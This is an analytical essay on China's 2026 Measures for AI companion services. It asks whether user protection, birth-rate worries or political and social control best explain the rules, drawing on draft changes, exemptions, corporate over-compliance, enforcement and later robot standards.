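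The argument is persuasive about what the rules can achieve. If AI partners are mostly a symptom of what keeps women single, removing them will leave women about as likely to marry as before, and somewhat lonelier. But AI partners could still make marriage less likely. A woman who would have put up with a dull first date out of loneliness may not bother if she has an AI partner to talk to at home, even if long hours and high rents are the main reasons she is single.

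### Acting on a fear

Concern about birth rates could have motivated officials even if the likely effect is small, because they may have thought it was large or worried that it would become large. Sheehan's scenario was about the future, and a regulator who waited for proof that AI was reducing marriages might have to wait ten years.

Early rules for chatbots would also cost the treasury very little, whereas subsidies for parents cost tens of billions of yuan. An official might reasonably support them for the sake of a few thousand births, particularly if the rules had other benefits.

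Chinese authorities have worried about marriage on little evidence before. *He is my savior, my guiding light in the dark*, a study of Chinese women with AI partners, describes official concern over "soft masculinity", a gentler male image popularized by Japanese and Korean pop culture. The authorities saw it as a sign of social decline that might lead men to abandon their traditional roles in romance and marriage. This earlier concern makes it plausible that officials would also worry about the effect of AI boyfriends on marriage.

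Officials could have acted on a fear that AI romance reduces marriages and births, however small the actual effect. But this also weakens the usual argument for the birth-rate explanation, because demographic figures then can't show that officials did act on that fear. China's falling birth rate gives its government a reason to dislike anything that keeps people single, including overtime, expensive flats, romance games with scripted boyfriends and AI companions. Having that reason doesn't show that it was why officials restricted AI companions.

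## The case that the rules serve ideological or social control

The control explanation doesn't depend on concern about births, but its supporters can mean different things by control. Some mean that the government wants to control what AI companions say. Others mean that it wants to watch users' emotional lives, or to steer how people form relationships. A clause in the rules that supports one of these claims may not support the others.

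### Control over what AI companions say

In *China Is Treating AI Companions as a National Security Risk* (2026), Leah Siskind and Nidhi Ummettala of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute focused on national security, call the rules consistent with China's "history of censorship and state oversight". They also credit China with "a genuine recognition" that companions can shape people's beliefs and behaviour, so in their view the government is both extending its control and responding to a real danger.

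Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) take a similar view of Chinese AI in general in *The party's AI*, a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute whose introduction is titled "From AI safety to political control". The report came out in the same month as the draft and isn't about companions, so it gives a reason to be suspicious when Chinese officials talk about safety, but no direct evidence about the Measures.

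Improve the News' *China mandates AI disclosure to combat user overdependence* presents a blunter version alongside an opposing reading. One unsigned summary attributes the crackdown to fear for the party's control, "not genuine concern for users", while the other praises the rules for protecting citizens from emotional manipulation.

The best textual evidence for this claim is Article 8(1). It bans content that endangers national security, incites people to subvert the state or overthrow the socialist system, or undermines national unity. It also bans "historical nihilism", the party's term for accounts of the past that belittle its leaders, heroes or achievements. Content must not contradict the core socialist values, twelve official virtues that include patriotism, harmony and equality. Other banned content includes terrorism, illegal religious activity, antagonism between social groups,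 pornography, gambling, rumours and defamation.

Suppose a man builds a persona of his late grandfather, who lived through the famine of 1959 to 1961. If the persona blames Mao Zedong for the deaths, the provider may have broken Article 8(1), even if the grandfather used to say the same thing. Protecting the man's mental health doesn't explain this restriction.

Article 11 applies similar limits to training data, which must come from lawful sources and fit the core socialist values. It also requires providers to make output safer through negative sampling (training a model on examples of what it should not produce) and adversarial training (provoking bad answers to correct them). Engineers can use both methods to stop a chatbot from encouraging suicide or from discussing the 1989 Tiananmen protests, so the methods alone don't show which aim mattered more to the drafters.

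Three other articles give officials ways to check on companies:

- **Article 22** requires a safety assessment when a company launches a companion service, adds companion functions or makes a major technical change. Passing one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users also triggers one, as does a possible risk to national security. The provincial internet regulator receives the report and shares information from it with other departments.
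- **Article 26** requires companies to file details of their algorithms under existing rules on recommendation algorithms. Regulators verify the filings every year.
- **Article 29** lets officials summon a company's legal representative or the person in charge when they find a fairly serious safety risk or after an incident. The company must then fix the problem.

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", which is why some translations call the assessment a security assessment. Officials could therefore summon a company over a politically awkward persona as well as over a suicide. But Article 23, which lists what an assessment must cover, doesn't mention political content, and the closest item is the handling of training data.

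### Why a trusted persona might worry censors

Censors can remove a web page or block a search term for everyone, but an AI companion writes a new reply for one person in a private conversation, so there is no public post to delete. The user may also be less critical of the reply. FDD describes companions as designed to remember personal details and simulate empathy to build trust, and to influence people over months or years. A woman who has confided in the same persona for two years might accept its opinion about Taiwan as she would a friend's.

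Scientific American's article on the draft, *China’s Plans for Humanlike AI Could Set the Tone*, points to growing evidence that chatbots are very persuasive. Companions also tend to agree with their users, so they may be more likely to reinforce people's political views than to change them. That could still trouble a censor, since a companion could reinforce a user's grievance against his local government.

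This gives censors a plausible reason to worry, but it isn't evidence that they acted on that worry. Siskind and Ummettala give no example of a companion changing someone's politics, and the main harms they cite are suicide and emotional dependence. They also want American agencies to study companions as a possible tool of foreign influence and radicalisation, so the worry isn't limited to one-party states.

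### The same duties in the 2023 rules

The main objection is that most of the political duties were not new. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) already covered services, including AI companions, that generate text, images, audio or video for the Chinese public.

| | 2023 generative AI rules | The Measures |
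|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Healthy development, national security, the public interest and citizens' rights | Almost the same |
| Political content | Must adhere to core socialist values; bans on subversion, separatism and extremism | Must not contradict core socialist values; similar bans, plus historical nihilism and illegal religious activity |
| Training data | Lawful sources, accuracy and diversity | Similar, but must also fit core socialist values |
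| Safety assessment | Services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people | Any new companion service, and the other cases in Article 22 |
| Users who break the law | Provider must report them to the authorities | No separate duty |
| Users in danger | No specific duty | Intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact |
| Dependence | Prevent it in minors | Ban on inducing it at any age |

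The older wording on core socialist values is arguably stricter, because it requires companies to uphold the values and not just avoid contradicting them. Singer and Sheehan explain that this requirement came without any test at first. Several months later, the CAC's standards committee set out how companies should check training data and output for illegal content. Companies were therefore already screening training data before Article 11 connected it with socialist values.

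SESEC, which follows Chinese standards for European organisations, found that the draft largely built on existing rules. Xin, the Fudan researcher, distinguished the draft's new prohibitions from the content that China's general internet rules had traditionally banned.

A government that only wanted to control political speech could therefore have enforced its existing rules. The CAC would probably have put similar clauses into new rules on almost any kind of chatbot, so their presence in the Measures is weak evidence of why officials chose to regulate companions.

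The objection doesn't account for everything in the Measures, which add some political prohibitions and extend assessments to small companion apps that might have escaped the 2023 test. But officials also removed some demands that were in the draft. The draft called for training data to reflect traditional Chinese culture as well as socialist values, according to Rahmat Lim's *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026), and the final text keeps only the socialist values. The draft's content bans applied to both users and providers, according to China Daily's *China seeks public feedback on draft rules for anthropomorphic AI services* (2025), but Article 8 of the final text applies only to providers. The second change matters less than it seems, because the 2023 rules still bind users.

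Standard wording can still matter to the people who write it. Chinese officials expect every online service to stay within the party's political limits, and they would be unlikely to exempt one where people discuss their private lives. Political control therefore explains part of the Measures' content much better than it explains why the CAC wrote them.

### Beyond content control

Singer and Sheehan saw the draft as a significant expansion of Chinese AI regulation. They wrote that early rules focused on how AI would affect existing controls on internet content, while the draft moved "well beyond" that to a broader range of risks to society. The final text fits this description. Of the six specific prohibitions in Article 8, only the first is mainly political, although the third mentions state secrets alongside trade secrets and personal privacy.

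They also found that China had spent three years simplifying compliance for AI companies to avoid harming their competitiveness. This counts against the claim in Improve the News that Beijing puts political stability before innovation. At the least, officials seem to have wanted both and made some concessions to companies.

If Singer and Sheehan are right, controlling speech was probably not the main new aim. But regulating a wider range of risks doesn't mean controlling less, since a regulator that once checked what a chatbot said may now also consider how the user feels about it. The ethics review rules of March 2026 show the same expansion. According to Latham & Watkins, they require expert review of certain high-risk AI activities that affect people's behaviour, emotions or health.

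### Monitoring users' emotional lives

Few serious writers claim that officials wrote the Measures to spy on people's feelings. *China*, an article about the draft by the German technology site Heise, says that China will "secretly monitor" human-like AI services. That wording refers to monitoring the services rather than their users, and it may be a mistranslation of the official phrase for "prudent" supervision, which appears in Article 3 of the final text. The title of Digital Doppelganger's newsletter article *Beijing Is Watching Your Chatbot Girlfriend* suggests surveillance, but the article says the government objects to dependency, distortion of reality and harm to the family.

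The rules do create monitoring, whatever the motive. Article 12 requires companies to collect users' ages and emergency contacts, and companies can reliably carry out the crisis duties in Article 13 only if software or staff analyse what users write. The draft was more explicit and, according to Singer and Sheehan, told providers to assess users' emotions and level of dependence.

An alert can also reveal a user's secrets. If a 24-year-old woman names her mother as her emergency contact and later tells her AI boyfriend that she is about to kill herself, the company must contact her mother, who may not have known about the AI boyfriend or the suicidal thoughts. The Measures don't specify how much the company should tell the mother. The alert might save the woman's life, but other users who hear about it might stop confiding in their companions.

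Under these duties, information goes mostly to companies and families. The Measures don't require companies to send users' chats to the government, and the items listed for the safety assessments don't include them. Officials can still seek more information, because Article 10 requires companies to keep network logs and Article 29 requires them to cooperate with inspections.

The 2023 rules already included a more direct form of state surveillance. Article 14 requires providers that find someone using generative AI for illegal activities to keep records and report it to the authorities. Someone who discussed a banned religious group with an AI companion might have had reason to worry about this before the Measures existed.

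Article 16 of the Measures requires companies to encrypt user data, control access to it, and let users copy and delete their chat histories. Companies need consent to share the data with third parties, and separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information from conversations. A government that mainly wanted a permanent record of people's confidences would have had little reason to require a delete option.

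Xinhua's claim that the rules give users "full control over their personal data" is overstated. Article 16 allows exceptions where other laws provide for them. China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to assist the police and state security agencies, so the rules protect users better against companies selling their data than against the government reading it.

American law and practice include some similar monitoring. The crisis referrals in California and New York also depend on detecting suicidal thoughts, but they don't involve relatives. Xin notes that from July 2027, companies must tell California's suicide prevention office each year how many crisis referrals they made. According to Just Security, however, OpenAI's systems and trained reviewers can alert parents who have linked their accounts to a teenager's, and in rare cases the police.

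The Chinese duty is more intrusive for adults, because it involves their emergency contact whether or not the adult agrees at the time. But it doesn't mention the police. Since governments and companies elsewhere accept some monitoring to prevent suicide, Article 13 is poor evidence that the Chinese government wants to monitor people's emotional lives for other reasons.

Identity checks could also be stricter. *Soft Porn-spewing Chatbots Need to Shut Up* (2026), a Shanghai opinion piece from City News Service, called for facial recognition to stop minors from avoiding protective modes. It objected to sexual content, such as a chatbot that played the user's boyfriend's younger brother and flirted with her. The Measures require effective steps to identify minors but don't mention facial recognition. Just Security found that Maoxiang, the ByteDance app to which Doubao users were directed, had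 a privacy policy dated 15 July under which it only "may" require age verification.

A technical standard could change how much companies monitor users' emotions. Singer and Sheehan describe a proposal from Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar on the CAC's standards committee, for deciding when a conversation counts as "emotional interaction". The rules would cover a conversation that met any two of three criteria: the AI has active emotion recognition, the results affect its replies, and it has a "structured empathetic style". This could give a company a reason to switch off emotion recognition in an ordinary assistant, so that fewer conversations would qualify. Doing so would reduce monitoring, but the assistant might also miss a user in distress.

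### Steering how people form relationships

The claim that the state wants to influence people's relationships fits the new parts of the Measures better. Xin, who broadly approves of the approach, gives the fullest account of this claim. Xin's paper mainly analyses the draft but notes changes in the final text. It describes Chinese policy as "active regulation embedded in real social relations and values". Xin thinks the California and New York laws, by contrast, treat AI as a neutral tool and let users decide how close to get to a chatbot, intervening mainly when someone's life is in danger.

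In Xin's account, Chinese regulators reject this approach. They expect companies to build values into a product from the start, which Xin connects with "value sensitive design", a term from American research on technology. The regulators see users as members of a family and a society, so they accept AI companions that comfort people, but not at the expense of real relationships. They therefore treat addiction and withdrawal from other people as matters for public institutions as well as private choice.

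Xin gives these institutions the aims of protecting vulnerable users, which restates the protective explanation, and keeping innovation consistent with the overall health of social relationships. These aims usually agree, but they can conflict when a user is content with an AI companion and has little interest in other people. Protecting social relationships might mean encouraging that user to go out more, even though protecting the user might mean leaving them alone.

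Xin works at a Chinese university and received funding from China's national social science fund for the research, so a favourable view of Chinese policy is unsurprising and the paper's reservations carry more weight. Xin acknowledges that people's values vary and may conflict, so it is hard to decide which ones an AI should follow. Xin also sees a tension between protecting users and respecting their autonomy, and thinks the effectiveness of both countries' approaches remains to be tested. In Legal Affairs Reference in August, Xin again described the balance between protection and autonomy as a key question for the Chinese model.

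Some Western commentators support the same idea. TechRadar's *China is banning AI-generated companions to encourage users to form real-life relationships* reports that therapists think the change is for the best, although its title wrongly implies a general ban. Just Security argues that no company should design a product to replace human relationships entirely. People can hold that view without wanting a government to decide which relationships are good.

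The newsletter Digital Doppelganger summarises Beijing's position as accepting AI companions unless they create dependency, distort reality or undermine "the family unit". It contrasts that position with a Western assumption that informed adults can manage their own emotional lives. The Measures don't use the phrase "the family unit", although their ban on harming users' real relationships would naturally include family ties.

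Rose Luqiu, the journalism professor in Hong Kong, told the New York Times, in an article reprinted by The Star, that AI apps offer "a relatively safer space" for communication, which is often lacking in China. If she is right, rules that push people back towards human company may push some of them towards people they can't speak to freely.

Others doubt that the government wants to steer people strongly away from AI companions. Slashdot's *Chinese Government Fears AI Might Replace Human Intimacy* quotes a Guardian report in which Liang Ge, a lecturer in digital sociology at the University of Manchester, says the government already recognises AI companions and related applications as a vital part of daily life. According to the report, ending the use of AI companions entirely would be hard. It also lists unmarried life, alongside loneliness and unemployment, among the social problems that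 worry the authorities, but the quoted text doesn't attribute that claim to an official.

### When paternalism becomes social control

Paternalism means restricting or steering people for their own good. Social control, as critics use the term, means steering people towards the life the state prefers, whether or not it is good for them. The same rule can do both. It helps to ask whose interests a duty serves, whether an adult can refuse it, and who decides what counts as harm.

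By these tests, most of the anti-dependence duties are mild paternalism. An adult can dismiss the two-hour reminder. The ban on virtual partners for minors is stricter, but many people accept limits for children that they would reject for themselves. Alerting an emergency contact overrides an adult's wishes, though in suicide cases the person may be about to die.

The ban on historical nihilism in Article 8(1), by contrast, protects the party's account of its past, and adults can't opt out of it by accepting the risk. The ban is political control, even though its presence in the Measures may be routine. Companies face the penalties, but users still lose access to the forbidden conversations.

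Article 10 is a harder case. It forbids companies from aiming to replace social contact, but it doesn't forbid an adult from having only AI friends. The Measures also don't require adults to meet people, date or explain why they are single. This limits what companies may try to do to people, which is a weaker form of control than telling people how to live. But if companies respond by removing companions altogether, users lose the choice anyway.

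The greatest risk of social control probably lies in Article 8(5), because it treats damage to real relationships as a harm whether or not those relationships are good. For example, a woman whose husband constantly belittles her might leave him after her AI companion tells her that she deserves better. Under the broader translation, in which any one element of the article is enough for a violation, the company may have broken the rule just by harming the marriage.

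A regulator who cared about the woman would want the companion to support her, provided its advice was sound, while one who cared mainly about keeping families together might want it to recommend patience. The article could support either decision, so its wording alone doesn't show whether officials intended to protect people or to direct their relationships. The draft was even broader, banning services that damage "social relationships", as Xin quotes it, while the final text refers to the user's own. That change brings the rule a little closer to protecting the user, although the woman's marriage would still count as one of her real relationships.

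## What the drafting, exemptions and enforcement suggest about motive

The wording of a clause such as Article 8(5) leaves open whether officials meant to protect people or to direct their relationships. There is better evidence of their motive in what they changed after consultation, whom they exempted, what they have enforced, and how they have treated similar products since.

### What each motive would lead one to expect

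| | If protection shaped the rules | If births shaped the rules | If control shaped the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest limits | Children and people in crisis | Romance for adults of marrying age | Political content, access to users' chats |
| Companions for older people | Allowed, with safeguards | Of little interest | Allowed, under supervision |
| Changes after consultation | Safeguards stay or improve | Romance rules tighten for adults | Ideological and reporting duties stay |
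| Agencies involved | Internet, education, health | Health, civil affairs | Internet, police |
| First targets of enforcement | Apps that harm users | Romance apps for adults | Apps with forbidden content |
| Romance games and robots | Limits where users become dependent | Limits on anything that competes with marriage | Limits on content |

These predictions apply only to a motive strong enough to change the text or its enforcement. Because such a table is easy to draw up after the event, the most useful rows are those where the columns clearly differ.

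### What changed between the draft and the final text

Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* provides the draft in English, and City-Yuwa translated the final text. The final text changes the draft in several directions.

| | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Minors | Guardian's consent for any emotional companionship | No virtual partners or relatives; consent for other companions only under 14 |
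| Older users | No simulation of their relatives or others close to them | No such ban; guidance and risk warnings |
| Minors' chat histories | Guardians may have them deleted | No such right for guardians |
| Suicide and self-harm | A human takes over the conversation | The provider intervenes and alerts a contact |
| Scope | Emotional interaction | Lasting emotional interaction, with tools exempt |
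| Training on users' chats | Separate consent for all of them | Separate consent for sensitive personal information |
| Major safety risks | Act, keep records and report to the authorities | Act and keep records |
| Fines | None | Up to 200,000 yuan |

Only the change for minors clearly made the rules on romance stricter, and it also loosened the rules on AI friendship. Under the draft, a 16-year-old girl needed her guardian's consent for any emotional companion. Under the final text, she can have an AI friend without consent, but she can't have an AI boyfriend even if her guardian approves.

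A People's Daily commentary that Huanqiu carried in April justified the ban by warning that virtual partners could waste children's study time, weaken their social skills and leave them helpless in later emotional setbacks. It also complained of hidden sexual and violent content, theft of private information, and "minor modes" that teenagers easily got around. 董 and 汪, two legal scholars at Xiamen University, also cite Chinese media reports from June 2025 that the chat app Zhumengdao had induced a 10-year-old girl to cut her wrist.

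The change from the draft mostly supports the protective explanation. The ban covers a virtual grandmother as well as a virtual boyfriend, which makes sense if officials feared that children would become too attached to machines but very little sense if they were thinking about births. The change also partly supports the control explanation, because the state took a decision that the draft had left to parents. Supporters of the birth-rate explanation could point to the remark about later emotional setbacks, since adults who can't cope with rejection may not marry.

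Officials loosened the rules for older users. The draft would have stopped a widow from talking to a persona with her late husband's voice, or to an imitation of a son who lives far away. That ban had an obvious protective use, because scammers could use an imitation of a grandson to defraud older people. Article 15 of the final text only requires providers to guide older people towards healthy use, warn them prominently of risks, and respond to their questions and requests for help.

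Officials who mainly wanted to keep people tied to their real families would have had good reason to keep the ban, because a simulated son might make a real son less likely to visit. Its removal therefore counts against a strong version of the social-control claim, but it has almost no bearing on the birth-rate motive.

The final text also removed guardians' right to have a child's history with a companion deleted. Geopolitechs had objected to this right in the draft, giving the example of a 16-year-old whose companion of several years was perhaps their only outlet, and whose parents could have the whole history deleted by sending an email. Guardians can still receive alerts, see a summary of the child's use, block characters and limit spending. Xin, the Fudan researcher, noted in a footnote that the right had been removed but did not explain why.

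Two other deletions matter for the claim that the state wanted to monitor people's emotional lives. One is the requirement that a human take over in a crisis, though its cost to companies is enough to explain why it was removed. The other, less well known, is a reporting duty. The draft required a provider that discovered a major safety risk involving users to report it to the authorities, but Article 24 of the final text omits this. Police and regulators have other ways to get information, including the 2023 rules on generative AI, but a government that saw companions mainly as a surveillance tool would hardly have removed a reporting duty from its own draft.

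The narrower scope and the weaker limits on training data look like concessions to industry. As Geopolitechs explained, Chinese AI services typically train on users' chats by default and let people opt out. Requiring separate consent would have made such data almost impossible to obtain. The final text keeps that requirement only for sensitive personal information. Much of what someone tells an AI lover may well be sensitive, so it's unclear how much companies gained, but any gain meant less privacy for users. This is weak evidence against the view that officials cared only about protecting users.

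Officials softened the political language in some places and tightened it in another. The draft's Article 6 encouraged companies to build an "application ecosystem consistent with the socialist core values", and its Article 3 referred to preventing "abuse and loss of control". Neither phrase is in the final versions of those articles. 董 and 汪 point out that Article 3 gained a commitment to give development and security equal weight. But Article 8 of the final text bans content that contradicts socialist values or spreads historical nihilism, and the draft's list of prohibited content mentioned neither. The rules therefore moved from encouraging companies to promote socialist values to banning content that contradicts them. This favours the control explanation, but only slightly, because the 2023 rules already required AI services to uphold socialist values.

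The highest band of the new fines covers harm to life or health. It does not cover companions that insult party heroes or keep women from marrying. This fits a protective motive best, although other Chinese laws already punish political offences, so the drafters had less need to cover them here.

### The companions that the government wants

Many of these changes helped companies, which suggests a motive that the three explanations leave out. The Chinese government wants a companion industry.

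On 21 August 2025 the State Council, which outranks the CAC, called for faster development of "companion type" applications in its opinions on "AI Plus", a policy for spreading AI through the economy. 董 and 汪 trace the idea to the 2017 national AI plan, which called for assistants capable of emotional interaction.

The CAC released its draft four months after the "AI Plus" opinions, along with an official commentary by Li Qiangzhi, a deputy director at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. According to a summary by Geopolitechs, Li cited the opinions' support for companion AI and wrote of a "warmer" intelligent society. He then warned of leaks of intimate data, irrational dependence that could lead to withdrawal from real life, and harm to vulnerable users. He mentioned the lawsuits against Character.AI and the action that Italy's data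 protection authority took against Replika.

Li's commentary, the nearest thing to an explanatory memorandum for the draft, gives the regulation three aims: to uphold human dignity, to prevent addiction and the "distortion" of ethical relations between people and AI, and to protect life and safety. Geopolitechs' summary contains nothing about marriage or births, though social withdrawal would have been a natural place to bring up marriage.

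Article 6 of the final text still promotes AI companion services. The draft encouraged their use for cultural purposes and for keeping older people company, but only if providers had fully demonstrated safety and reliability. The final version drops that condition and adds care for children and support for particular groups. It also promises state support for domestic algorithms, software frameworks and chips, which is ordinary industrial policy. 段 and colleagues at the law firm Han Kun describe the treatment of older users as "encourage and constrain".

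An official worried about births might have wanted the addition of childcare more than any other change, because a machine that minds a toddler could make having children easier. Nothing indicates that anyone added it for that reason, and makers of AI toys would have wanted it too.

The "AI Plus" policy makes it unlikely that China's leaders saw AI companions in general as a threat to the birth rate. It is weaker evidence about their view of romantic companions, because officials may have been thinking of products such as talking speakers for pensioners when they wrote "companion type". The policy fits the control explanation fairly well, because a government can promote a product and still insist on supervising it.

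The drafting history makes the exemption for adults stronger evidence about motive. The draft's provisions for minors covered "emotional companionship services" without singling out romance. Officials added a ban on virtual partners during revision and applied it only to people under 18, so they had AI romance specifically in mind and the adult exemption was not an oversight. They could also have set a daily limit for adults or stopped companies from advertising AI boyfriends, but they did neither. If raising births had been a leading motive, the revision would have been an opportunity to act on it.

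A defender of the birth-rate explanation might argue that officials chose vague duties and left companies to restrict adult romance themselves because an open ban would have caused outrage. That is possible, but it requires officials to have wanted this result, predicted how companies would react, and then left the dedicated romance apps open.

### Whether the signatories deal with population policy

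Of the five agencies that issued the Measures, only the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) has an obvious connection with population, so someone looking for a demographic motive might find its signature suspicious.

However, the NDRC signs many of China's AI rules, so its signature on the companion rules is little or no evidence of a birth-rate motive. It approved the 2023 measures on generative AI, which have no particular relevance to marriage. In May 2026 it joined the CAC and the industry ministry in issuing a policy on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for people), according to the CAC's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026).

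The health commission and the Ministry of Civil Affairs didn't sign the 2026 rules, which is weak evidence against the birth-rate explanation. A missing signature doesn't prove that the government had no interest in a ministry's subject. The education ministry approved the 2023 rules but didn't sign the 2026 ones, which include an article devoted to minors.

The Measures don't describe what each agency contributed. Article 4 assigns supervision to each department "according to its duties", and none of the duties that follow concerns population.

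### Why large apps removed more than the rules required

Companies over-comply with a vague rule when they stand to lose much more by breaking it than by being too cautious. The Measures put general-purpose apps such as Doubao in that position.

"Lasting emotional interaction" has no precise test, and users had made many kinds of characters. ByteDance would have had to judge which of them qualified, then watch for dependence and suicidal crises. It would also have had to ask for emergency contacts, which most of Doubao's users would presumably have found strange when they only wanted help with an email or a recipe.

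Article 25 created a more serious danger for companies than the fines, which were too small to matter. App stores must check whether an app that offers companions has completed its safety assessment and filings, and they can suspend or remove an app that breaks the rules, so a problem with one feature could get a company's whole app suspended or removed.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI characters brought in 1 percent of an app's yearly profit, and that keeping them created a 2 percent chance of losing the app for a year. The expected loss would be 2 percent of yearly profit, twice what the characters earned, so a manager would close the feature even if they were 98 percent sure that nothing would happen.

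A dedicated companion app faces a different choice, because the characters are its whole business. That explains why ByteDance closed the feature on Doubao and sent users to its companion app, Maoxiang. According to Just Security, Chinese media reported that Maoxiang already had a review and anti-addiction system. A Beijing Daily investigation found that its minor mode left only four characters: a physics teacher, a homework helper, an English teacher and a tutor in classical Chinese. Adults could still choose from the rest. On paper, this is close to what the Measures require, though teenagers could still get past it with an adult's identity or phone number.

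Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba all acted within about two weeks, so regulators may have privately told them to close their companion features. The timing would fit equally well if their legal departments had simply read the same text and faced the same deadline. And if regulators had told the companies to end adult romance, ByteDance would have been reckless to direct its customers to another app where they could continue it.

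The loss of adult partners on Doubao and Qwen is thus weak evidence of what officials wanted. If the closures had a probability of 0.8 with officials who wished to end adult romance, and 0.7 with officials who didn't, seeing them would multiply the odds of that wish by only about 1.14. (The figures are again invented, but the second could hardly be low, given the incentives.)

Officials bear some responsibility for the result because they wrote the vague definition. Article 20 also requires companies to warn users before ending a service but sets no minimum notice, so a company could end a two-year relationship with less than two weeks' warning. Anyone thinking hard about attached users would have seen this problem. The omission weakens the case that officials meant to protect users, or at least suggests that they were careless about it, but it isn't evidence that they wanted to raise the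 birth rate.

### Enforcement since July

No fine or closure order under the Measures seems to have become public by early December 2026. In early August, Just Security reported that smaller companion apps were still running and that it was unclear whether apps like Maoxiang would face closer scrutiny.

The lack of a known penalty in the first five months is weak evidence about motive, because all three explanations are compatible with a slow start. Under Article 27, provincial regulators review companies' safety assessments once a year, so many of the first reviews may not be finished until 2027. Regulators can also start with a warning, or summon a company without announcing it.

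The continued operation of the romance apps bears on motive. If officials had wanted adults to give up AI lovers, Maoxiang would have been the easiest target in the country, since it belongs to a large, well-known company that had just publicly invited Doubao's users to move there. Leaving it open counts against that motive much more than against the protective explanation, provided the app follows the rules. But a regulator focused on children should have dealt with the app's weak age checks early, and if they remain unchanged after the first annual review, the protective explanation will look weaker too.

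State media have continued to describe adult users without much alarm. In August, Beijing Review's *Heart meets bot* (2026) presented the policy as an effort to "safeguard mental health" as AI companions become popular with young and old. China Daily's November feature on AI companionship opens with Zhao Jie, a 27-year-old who was angry after someone bumped into her on the subway but "did not call a friend or message her boyfriend". The newspaper used the scene to introduce the benefits of companions and the risk of relying on them too much, though a demographer might have used it to illustrate AI coming between a couple.

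Romance games are a cleaner comparison because they compete for the same women's attention. The Measures don't mention them. Games whose characters speak only scripted lines fall outside the definition in Article 2 because they don't provide AI interaction, but a game character that uses AI to keep up a personal relationship might be covered. 董 and 汪 want an explicit exemption for AI characters whose conversation stays within the game and avoids subjects such as self-harm, presumably because the current rules could apply to them.

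Officials have had years to restrict the scripted games on demographic grounds, and there is no sign that the Measures led to any such restriction. The rules distinguish between products by their technology and the risk of dependence, not by how well they substitute for a husband.

### Later rules on virtual humans and robots

If concern about births had driven the companion rules, it should have shown up again when officials turned to more lifelike products, because a product with a talking face or a warm body is presumably a closer substitute for a spouse than text on a phone.

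The CAC published draft rules on digital virtual humans, such as computer-generated presenters, idols and customer service staff, in early April 2026, about a week before it issued the final Measures. It took comments on the draft until 6 May. According to 段 and colleagues, the draft is mainly about whose identity a figure uses. A company would need a person's separate consent to use their sensitive personal information to model them, and would have to delete the figure if they withdrew consent. The draft also regulates the use of dead people's likenesses, forbids degrading portrayals, and requires a visible "digital human" label throughout.

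The lawyers connect these duties with confusion about identity, false advertising and fraud. They also see a risk of emotional dependence when a figure looks like a celebrity or a dead relative, but their detailed account includes no concern about marriage. The draft protects minors and requires content checks, so it gives some support to both the protective and the control explanations.

The more recent test is a set of guidelines on robot research and development, which the Ministry of Science and Technology issued on 30 November. Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) reports that robots must not pass themselves off as human, and that people must be able to interrupt or stop them. Developers of robots for children, older people and people with disabilities should prevent over-reliance and emotional manipulation, but the guidelines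 do not list single adults in their twenties among these vulnerable groups.

Two days later, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology proposed a mandatory national standard on the ethical design of humanoid robots. It is one of nine planned standards, most of them on matters such as electrical safety, and the public can comment until 9 December. Xinhua's report makes clear that this is a plan to write a standard, so the details may change. Robots would have to keep telling people that they are robots, limit "excessive emotional companionship", avoid inducing dependence, and have a one-touch control to turn off their emotional mode. Users would have to confirm any intimate physical contact in advance. (Prada (2026), in *China Is Trying to Stop People From Falling in Love With Robots*, joked that buyers would need the robot's consent, but the confirmation has to come from the user.)

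*Humanoid robot ethics standard* (Stan, 2026) reports the ministry's stated reason, which is that "the distortion of human-robot emotional bonds" threatens dignity. Li Qiangzhi had used almost the same language about the companion rules a year earlier. The idea goes a little beyond preventing harm, because it assumes that there is a proper relationship between people and machines, and that a bond can be distorted even when the person is content. This somewhat supports the claim that officials want to steer how people form relationships, but it isn't evidence that they were trying to raise the birth rate.

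According to Stan, one of the companies now helping to draft the robot standard is UBTech, which makes lifelike companion robots for adults. Its involvement is also hard to reconcile with a campaign against adult romance. UBTech launched the robots, in male and female versions, on 30 June, the day Tencent removed its companion feature. Global Times' *Chinese tech firm unveils ‘robot companion,’ sparking debate* (2026) reported that the most expensive model cost 990,000 yuan (about $137,000) and that only adults could buy or use one. The state-run newspaper asked whether such products would cure loneliness or threaten real relationships.

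Chinese ministries often involve manufacturers in technical standards, so UBTech's role doesn't mean officials approve of everything it sells. The robots are also too expensive to affect the marriage rate. But adults can buy them openly, and the proposed standard would let owners decide whether to leave the emotional mode on.
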